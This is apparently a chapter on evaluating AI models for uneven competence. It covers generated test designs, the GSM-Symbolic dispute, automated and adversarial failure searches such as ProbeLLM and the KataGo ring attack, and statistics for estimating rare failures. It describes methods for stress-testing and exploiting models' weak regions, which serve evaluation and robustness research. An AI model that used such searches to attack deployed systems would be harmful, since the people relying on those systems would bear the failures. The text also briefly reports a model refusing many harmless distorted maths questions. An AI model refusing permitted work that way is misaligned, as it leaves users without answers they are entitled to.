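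| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has a 1 in exactly three of items 2 to 6. Any two columns both have a 1 in at least one of these items, because three and three make more than five. No two columns are identical, so each has a 1 somewhere that the other has a 0. Both have a 0 in item 1. Five items can cover at most four factors in this way, so ten factors need at least six items. Twelve items are enough to cover every combination of values for any three factors.

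For word problems, A to F might stand for a decimal, an irrelevant detail, a change of units, a question at the start, numbers in words and an unusual name. Item 2 has these six features and none of the other four, so it could read: "How many metres of ribbon does Thessaly have left if she buys two point five metres, uses eighty centimetres and owns three pairs of scissors?" The answer is 1.7 metres.

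If the model fails on this item, any of the ten factors or 45 pairs could be responsible, and the tester has to change one factor at a time to find out which. The method also assumes that a bad combination causes failure nearly every time. That assumption suits patchy competence, but if a combination causes failure only one time in ten, a single item will usually miss it. The test may also miss a failure that needs three particular values together, because three factors have eight combinations and the test has only six items.

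### Where the factors come from

The arithmetic doesn't help with choosing the factors. For a test of addition, they could come from several places:

| Source | Example of a factor |
|---|---|
| Specification of the task | Whether the numbers can be negative |
| Boundary cases | Whether one of the numbers is zero |
| Training distribution | Whether the sum appears in a familiar format |
| Tokenizer | Whether the number of digits is a multiple of three |
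| Known mechanism | How many columns add up to 9 or 10 |

The specification and its boundary cases are the same for every model, but the other sources vary between models. Companies don't always publish the details, but a tester can sometimes work them out. Bie and colleagues inferred how Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits by sending numbers of different lengths to Anthropic's token-counting service and finding that the count rose by one token for every three digits.

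### A small addition test

In random sums, longer numbers have more close carries, so it is hard to tell whether a model fails because of the length or the carries. A generated test can vary them separately. The number of digits left over after the last three-digit token depends on length, but a tester can get round this by using three neighbouring lengths each time:

| | No digits left over | One left over | Two left over |
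|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 digits | 31 digits | 32 digits |
| Medium | 60 digits | 61 digits | 62 digits |
| Long | 90 digits | 91 digits | 92 digits |

At each of the nine lengths, the tester generates ten sums with no close carries, ten with 6 and ten with 12, for a total of 270.

A program can build each sum from right to left. It picks a total for the column, subtracts any carry coming in, and splits the rest at random into two digits. Columns with a close carry get a total of 9 or 10, and the rest get some other total. For example, column totals of 13, 9, 4, 10, 6 and 7, starting with the units, could give

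$$524{,}156+236{,}337=760{,}493,$$

which has close carries in the tens and the thousands. It is best to keep close carries apart, so that one never feeds into another, and to keep the leftmost total below 9, so that the answer never has an extra digit.

If a model makes only independent carry slips and gets 2% of close carries wrong, its accuracy should be 100% on items with no close carries, 89% on items with 6 and 78% on items with 12, whatever their length. If accuracy is higher at 30, 60 and 90 digits than at neighbouring lengths, tokenization is probably the cause. If accuracy falls with length even on items with no close carries, neither carry slips nor tokenization is enough to explain the errors.

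Every comparison uses all 270 sums, which gives 90 for each number of close carries. With groups of that size and accuracy around 80%, a difference of less than 10 points could easily be luck. Nine of the 27 combinations would cover every pair of values, but because slips happen at random, the tester would still need many sums for each.

The best current models would almost always pass this test. GPT-6.1 Sol's errors on very long sums suggested that it gets at most about 0.06% of close carries wrong. At that rate, 12 close carries would cause a failure less than 1% of the time. A tester could instead use sums of about 300 digits with 140 close carries, more than twice the usual number, and expect the model to fail about 8% of them.

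### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known test built from templates uses school mathematics. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of word problems, and generated 50 new versions of each. They tested 25 models. They also added extra conditions to the questions, such as a discount for large bills, and in a separate test added details that shouldn't affect the answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

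| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesized that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training and can't reason logically.

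Much of the debate since then has been about the second column of scores. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. For a model with a true accuracy of 88%, the standard error is 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points could be luck. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. When they analyzed the models together, they found weak evidence of a decline.

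Two of those four significant results look doubtful for another reason. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same score and standard deviation on the new questions, although their scores on the original questions were 17 points apart. The two versions of Llama3-8b also match exactly on the new questions, although they were 13 points apart on the original ones. One score in each pair may be a copying error.

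The new questions may also have been harder because their numbers were larger. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as an example, the original question had 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts critique estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is as large as most of the model's overall drop, though it comes from a single template.

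Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that models such as Gemma2-9B add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also argued that anyone who truly understood a question would solve either every renamed version or none, so ordinary random variation is the wrong standard. They accepted that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions. Their argument may be right about a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't help establish whether scores actually fell.

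A larger reanalysis suggests that accuracy did fall for some models. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and accounted for which versions came from the same question. The change in accuracy was significant for eight models, compared with about one expected by chance. But they confirmed that the new questions tend to contain larger numbers, and when they adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

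The eight models also received worked examples in four other formats. Five models showed no significant drop in any of these formats. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Llama-3-8B often returned nothing in unfamiliar formats. The same drop in score can therefore have different causes in different models.

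A tester can avoid some of this trouble by including the original values in a template's ranges and by comparing new questions with others whose numbers are just as large. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that researchers who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted them.

Filling the blanks at random can also make a model look more robust than it is. Mondorf and colleagues found that random versions lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy by 2.2%, while versions found by searching for difficult ones lowered it by 9.0%.

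### Irrelevant or ambiguous details

The drops caused by details meant to be irrelevant were far too large to be luck, and the ICLR Blogposts critique found them significant for every model. The dispute here is about whether the details were irrelevant. Adding such a detail is a metamorphic test, since the answer should stay the same, but the test works only if a sensible reader would agree that the detail doesn't change the answer.

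*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a blog post, describes repeating the test in March 2026 on two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and on GPT-4o. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. Across all 945, accuracy fell almost exactly as it had in 2024. But many of the new details were ambiguous. In one, officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change his total.

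GPT-5.5 then reviewed each detail and kept only the 117 (12%) it judged irrelevant. Adding these lowered accuracy by at most two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. A different model, given the same judging task, kept 36% of the details, and again there was no detectable drop.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the effect. But the filter kept only details that GPT-5.5, itself a language model, recognized as irrelevant, so it may have removed the very items that would have fooled the other models. Human judges would be a better check. Contrast pairs would also help, because a model that answers correctly about both the small and the rotten kiwis must be using the meaning of the remark.

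### Common and rare versions of the same task

Some tasks have a version that is common on the internet and another that is just as simple but rare. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They expected the models to do better on common tasks and on answers that look like ordinary text, because the models had learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text.

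For example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It scored 42% on the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% on a rare form. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% of the time when the result was unlikely.

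Difficulty is unlikely to explain these differences, since multiplying by 7/5 is no harder than multiplying by 9/5 for anyone who follows the instruction. A tester can also use the comparison to choose factors before seeing any failures, by asking which versions of a task people rarely write about.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, closed many of these gaps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 correctly made acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9%. At first sight, it did equally well on common and rare versions of all five tasks they tried.

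The gap reappeared when they made the items harder. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order is rarer than sorting them into alphabetical order, and o1 did worse at the rarer task when all the words began with the letter i. They also tested ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. The model decoded both equally well when the message was a likely sentence, but did worse with the shift of 12 when the message was unlikely. Across the cipher test, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

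When a model gets nearly every item right, a factor can look harmless only because the items are too easy. The tester can make the items harder, as McCoy and colleagues did, or compare how many tokens the model used. Even where accuracy was almost identical, o1 used far more tokens for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than for the common ones.

The direction of a task can also matter. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift-cipher message correctly but got the encoding task wrong, even though its intermediate steps were correct. This result came from very few attempts, but it suggests a simple metamorphic test, which checks that encoding a message and then decoding the result gives back the original.

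### Altered competition problems

The best models solve nearly all school mathematics, so researchers have more recently altered competition problems instead. *RIDE* (2025) used a language model to rewrite questions from two American competitions, AMC and AIME, over several rounds. GPT-5 removed questions that were unsolvable or had wrong answers, and people checked the rest. Most models did significantly worse on the rewritten questions. But the rewriting was meant to make the questions harder, so the drop doesn't show that the models had only a shallow grasp of the originals.

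*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorts the text of AIME problems in 13 fixed ways. Of the eight models tested, the frontier ones mostly handled the distortions, but Claude refused to answer many of the distorted questions. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some distortions. We would expect such near-total failures from patchy competence, and they depend on the form of the question, not the mathematics. A refusal isn't evidence that Claude couldn't solve the problem, so testers should count refusals separately, as they should answers that hit an output limit.

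### Unchosen factors and artificial items

A generated test covers only the factors that someone thought to include. For instance, covering every pair of values for size, length and last digit would not expose the weak classes of the base-11 Collatz model.

An easy precaution is to let everything outside the plan vary at random, which protects against overlooking common factors but not rare ones. Suppose half of all possible items have an eleventh property. There is a 97% chance that the six items above will include some with the property and some without. If only one possible item in 1,000 has the property, there is a 99.4% chance that none of the six will.

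Generated items may also be unlike anything the model is given in use. In the addition test, only about one random 30-digit sum in 100 would have 12 or more close carries, and fewer than one random 90-digit sum in 100 million would have none. The average score on the 270 sums therefore does not estimate accuracy on random sums, let alone on the sums people ask for. The tester can use the results to estimate how often the model gets a close carry wrong and apply that rate to realistic sums.

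For failures with no such formula, the tester needs a sample of real requests to see how often the factor occurs. Few people distort their questions on purpose, so the losses on distorted AIME problems may hardly affect users. But people asking for help with their own affairs often include irrelevant details, while school word problems usually include only the numbers needed for the answer. Questions altered by adding irrelevant details may therefore be closer to real use, in that respect, than the benchmark they came from.

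## Adaptive and adversarial search for failures

An adaptive search uses the items already tried to help choose the next ones, so the tester can start with only a rough idea of where a model is weak. The simplest methods use only the positions of earlier items. Others also use the results, adding more items where the model has begun to fail.

### Keeping tests apart

If a fraction θ of inputs fail, ordinary random testing takes 1/θ tests on average to find the first failure, however the failing inputs are arranged. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, tried to reduce this number by spreading tests apart. This should help when failing inputs form blocks or strips, but not when they are scattered points.

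One of their examples is a program that takes two numbers between 0 and 10 and should check whether $x+y>4$. It mistakenly checks whether $x+y>3$, so it fails on a diagonal strip that contains 3.5% of the inputs. If the program passes a test at (2.2, 2.2), a second test at (2.1, 2.1) would be a poor choice, because it is so close to the first that it will probably pass too.

A computer chooses each new test by drawing ten random candidates, measuring how far each is from its nearest earlier test, and picking the one with the greatest distance. On 12 numerical programs with planted errors, this method reduced the average number of tests needed to find a failure by between 1% and 52%. The reduction was at least 34% for nine of the programs, and the largest was from 1,431 tests to 686.

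Spacing can't help much more than that without some clue about where the failures are. If inputs fall into 512 equally common classes and a program fails on exactly one, random testing takes 512 tests on average. Trying each class once, in random order, takes about 257.

The method also needs a measure of distance that places failing inputs close together. The base-32 Collatz model failed on every number ending in ten or more 1s in binary. These numbers are 1,023, 2,047, 3,071 and so on, each 1,024 apart, so spacing the tests by size would not help find them. If we call two numbers close when their last binary digits match, the same failures form one block. But a tester would choose that measure only after guessing that binary endings matter. For questions in ordinary language, testers usually rely on distances between embeddings, which may or may not group a model's failures together.

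### How ProbeLLM searches

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use results to guide the search. Their program starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong, and a second language model writes new questions based on them. It does this in two ways:

- In *broad search*, the program groups the questions so far by their embeddings, shows the writer a typical question from each group, and asks for one on a different topic.
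- In *local search*, the writer makes small changes to one question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the tested model fails on similar ones.

The new questions form a tree, in which each question branches off from an earlier one. To decide where to add the next question, the program gives every branch $v$ a score of

$$\frac{E_v}{N_v}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_v}}.$$

$N_v$ is the number of questions tried on that branch, $E_v$ is how many of those the model failed, and $N$ is the number tried on all the branches that start from the same point. The first term favours branches with a high failure rate, the second favours branches with few questions, and the constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The program follows the branch with the highest score, and it chooses between broad and local search in the same way.

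Suppose the program has tried 16 questions on a probability branch, of which the model failed eight, and four on a geometry branch, of which it failed one. With $\beta=1$, the scores are

$$0.50+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{16}}=0.93 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{4}}=1.12.$$

The program therefore asks about geometry next, although the failure rate there is lower, because four questions are too few to judge by. If the model passes the next two geometry questions, that branch's score falls to 0.88 and the program returns to probability, which by then scores 0.94. With $\beta=0.5$, the program would have chosen probability straight away.

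The program uses only questions with definite answers. The writer can search the web and run Python code to work out a reference answer, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the tested model's answer matches it.

After the search, a language model describes each error. The program then groups the failures by both question and error description, since grouping by question alone would tend to sort them by topic and mix different kinds of mistake. Finally, a language model describes each group using a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right.

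These pairs should keep the description from becoming too broad, which is a risk when a group contains only failures. Five annotators rated how faithfully the descriptions summarized the failures, and the average was 4.3 out of 5. The ratings don't measure whether the model would fail on new questions that fit a description.

### Results on twelve models

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 500 questions each, starting from five benchmarks. The average error rate ranged from 37% for gpt-oss-20b to 80% for Llama-3.1-8B. For four of the models, failures on the original benchmarks formed two to six groups per model, compared with 10 to 19 for the failures that the search found.

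A model with more groups of failures doesn't necessarily have more kinds of weakness. Across the 12 models, the number of groups closely tracked the error rate, partly because a model that fails more often supplies more failures to group. For the five models with figures in the study, 32% to 51% of failures fitted no group. These may be scattered errors or belong to regions the search had barely explored.

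In a separate comparison of model generations, the error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups fell from 16 to five. One of those five was about hyperfine splitting, a specialized topic in spectroscopy.

The error rates also depend on which model writes the questions. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Tested model | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
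|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini scores about the same as GPT-5.2 on questions written by Claude, but ten points lower than GPT-5.2 on questions written by Llama. Llama is weaker at writing questions, so its questions may contain more mistakes, or they may expose different weaknesses.

### Other automated generators

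An earlier program, *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), searches over topics instead of single questions. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposed five topics and wrote 50 questions on each. After every round, it was given the tested model's accuracy on each topic so far and told to propose topics on which accuracy would be low. GPT-4 used Wikipedia articles or Python libraries that the tested model didn't have access to, which let it write questions harder than it could answer unaided. A run cost about $15.

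The study also measured how much the feedback contributed. On existing history benchmarks, the best model got about 10% of questions wrong. Its error rate rose to 26% on difficult topics that GPT-4 proposed without seeing any results, and to 44% on topics it proposed after seeing them. Model rankings also changed on some of the topics. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

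In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for things that image generators can't draw reliably. Their program starts with 758 objects and adds attributes one at a time, so "dog" leads to "jumping dog". It generates 25 images for each description and counts the description as a weak slice if fewer than 80% of them match it. The program found over 247,000 weak slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator.

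To save time, the program skips every extension of a description that has already failed, on the assumption that extra attributes only make a drawing harder. The researchers acknowledge exceptions, such as "a red strawberry" being easier than "a strawberry", but consider them rare. The same assumption would be badly wrong for Bhatia's 15-puzzle model, which fails on the easiest boards. A search that started from those boards would have skipped nearly all the boards the model can solve.

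Huang and colleagues describe several other generators from 2025. ACE selects which capabilities to test next, FACT-AUDIT uses several language models to look for errors in fact-checking, and APT collects failures for further training.

All these searches have little information to guide them until the model fails at something. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also use near-failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an opponent for a model that generates board-game moves. On each turn, the opponent plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The opponent can therefore steer towards positions where the model is more likely to fail, even while the model is still playing legally.

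### The opponent that beat KataGo

The best-known success of this approach was in Go, a board game in which players capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The new program played only against fixed copies of KataGo, and it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

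The first winning strategy tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opposing program was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. After the researchers blocked this strategy, training produced another, in which KataGo builds a ring of connected stones and the opponent captures all of it. The opponent used this strategy to win over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

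The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins only by steering the game into a failure region, a kind of position that hardly ever arises in normal play. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local rule to evaluate whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule doesn't work for large rings.

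### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training games. The researchers also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an opponent learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. Finally, they trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new opponents against each defended program:

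| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that the opponent that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo nearly always beat the opponents from earlier rounds. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

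Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, as KataGo's developer confirmed for two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. They differed in details that people can easily disregard, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. The one new attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

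Fixing the failures a search has found may leave most of the region they came from unfixed, so testers should run a new search on the retrained program as well as retest the old failures. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how current Go programs would do.

### Search results and failure rates

A high failure rate in a search doesn't mean a high failure rate in use. If a model fails on 60% of the items a search selects, the search is good at finding difficult items, but the model could still fail on one request in ten or one in a million. Likewise, ProbeLLM's 29% failure rate for GPT-5.2 doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 fails in use.

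It is possible to correct for the selection if the tester knows how likely each item was to be chosen. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of item $x$ in actual use and $q(x)$ its probability in the search. The tester gives each result a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, so items that the search favoured count for less. For $n$ independent items with results $C_i$ (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), the estimated failure rate is

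$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i.$$

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. It gives the right answer on average, provided the search has some chance of choosing every item on which the model can fail.

Suppose a tester suspects that a model does badly on a class of items that makes up 1% of actual use. The tester draws 90 of 100 test items from that class and ten from everything else. The model fails on 60 items, all in the class. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, so the estimated failure rate in actual use is 60 × 0.011 / 100, or about 0.67%.

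Suppose the model also fails on one of the other ten items. That failure has a weight of 0.99/0.1 = 9.9, so the estimate jumps from 0.67% to 10.6%. The 90 items from the suspected class give almost no information about the other 99% of use, and ten items are too few to measure it. Large weights like this are a sign that the estimate depends on a few items. The problem is worse if the search never draws from some part of the inputs, because failures there can't appear in the results and no weighting can correct for them.

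For most searches by language models, nobody can calculate the weights. The chance that ProbeLLM produces a particular question depends on the writer, the web pages it found and all the earlier results. The chance that a user would ask that exact question is just as hard to know. A tester with real usage data can correct for the mix of topics, but the search will still have selected the questions within each topic for being difficult.

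### Failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling is most valuable when failures are so rare that random testing would find none. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested programs that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. After training on 300,000 attempts, the typical body-control program fell about once in 110,000. The researchers trained a network on records from earlier in training, when the program fell more often, to predict the chance of failure from each starting position.

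The search generated many starting positions and ran the program from the one with the highest predicted risk. It took a median of 33 attempts to find a failure for the body and five for the car, compared with about 110,000 and 1,000 for random testing.

To estimate the failure rate, they drew positions at random and ran each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They proved that this gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. A position with a predicted risk of 1% has a one in ten chance of being run, so a failure there counts ten times. But if the network predicts a one-in-a-million risk for a class of positions where the program always fails, only one in 1,000 of those positions is run, and each failure counts 1,000 times. Most estimates would then miss the class, and a few would be far too high.

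Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes early versions of a program fail in similar ways to the final one. This assumption can be false when competence is patchy. One of Charton's divisor models went from always right to always wrong on a class of pairs within two rounds of training. Predictions based on the earlier version would have steered tests away from those pairs.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a small transformer, given artificial random text, would pick a particular token as its top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. They found the true rates separately with over four billion runs.

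One group of methods used importance sampling, with a search for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. These methods depend on the search finding real examples, and will probably give an estimate of zero if it can't.

The other group of methods needed no examples. One method splits the model's internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then treats them as independent. It can therefore combine 65,536 observations of each part into about four billion artificial states and count how many would produce the token. Suppose the model produces the token only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000. The method then estimates a rate of one in 100 million. But if one input in 100,000 belongs to a class that makes both parts extreme at once, the true rate is at least 1,000 times higher. The sample has about an even chance of containing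 no inputs from that class.

Both groups did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem with a method that works on the model's internal states instead of text.

Testers can also extrapolate from the worst cases observed, much as engineers use a century of river levels to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. They need the probability that the model fails each item, not just the result of one attempt. If the highest failure probability is 0.01% among 100 items, 0.1% among 1,000 and 1% among 10,000, the trend suggests about 10% among 100,000.

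This works only if untested items continue the trend. A patchy model could have a failure probability below 0.001% on each of the 10,000 items in the sample and close to 100% on a class that makes up one input in 100,000. The sample has a 90% chance of containing nothing from that class, in which case the results would not indicate that the class exists.

### Searches that find nothing

When a search finds no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the search didn't draw its items at random from actual use. The result is more reassuring the better the search is at finding failures that exist.

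A tester can measure how often a search finds weaknesses by running it on models whose weaknesses are known. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a certain kind of weak class. If the search finds such classes 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds them only 36% of the time, as Domino did in tests with known weak slices, the chance falls only to 39%. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, so detection rates measured on them could be too high.

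KataGo shows that a search can miss weaknesses that exist. Its training amounted to a long search for them, since it played enormous numbers of games against an opponent of equal strength, but it didn't learn to defend its rings. Later, in three of the nine rounds of attack and defence, the opponents did fairly badly, which made those versions of KataGo look more robust. But the last opponent beat every version, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that those earlier opponents had probably got stuck during training.

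A result of no failures is more convincing if several searches reach it using different methods, such as different writers, starting questions or measures of distance. Running the same search for longer helps less if it never covers some kinds of question.

### Faulty questions and answers

When a language model writes the test, some apparent failures will be mistakes in the test. Human checks of AutoBencher's questions found errors in about 5%, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to about 7% in history and science. In ProbeLLM, annotators judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct.

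These error rates are low enough for testing a weak model, but not a strong one. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong reference answer, and a model answers 99% of the other questions correctly. It fails about ten of those 950 questions but is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so more than 80% of its recorded failures are false.

An adaptive search can make this worse. If the writer often makes mistakes about some topic, the tested model will seem to fail there, and the search will produce more questions on that topic. The result can look just like a failure region, with a high failure rate and an obvious common theme.

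A weak topic can also be mislabeled even when the answers are correct. AutoBencher identified "Probability of two dependent events" as a weak topic, but the sample questions include one about rolling a 1 on a die and then getting tails on a coin, which are independent events. A developer who followed the label and trained the model on dependent events would be working on the wrong problem.

Before reporting a weakness, someone should solve a sample of the failed questions without looking at the reference answers. Checking only whether the grader applied those answers correctly isn't enough, because the answers themselves may be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' human checks, the automatic judge's decisions about whether an answer matched the reference always matched people's, but some of the references were wrong.

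A few of the questions the model passed need checking too. If the question writer and the tested model share a false belief, the model's wrong answer matches the wrong reference answer and counts as a success. This is most likely when the writer is the same model or a closely related one.
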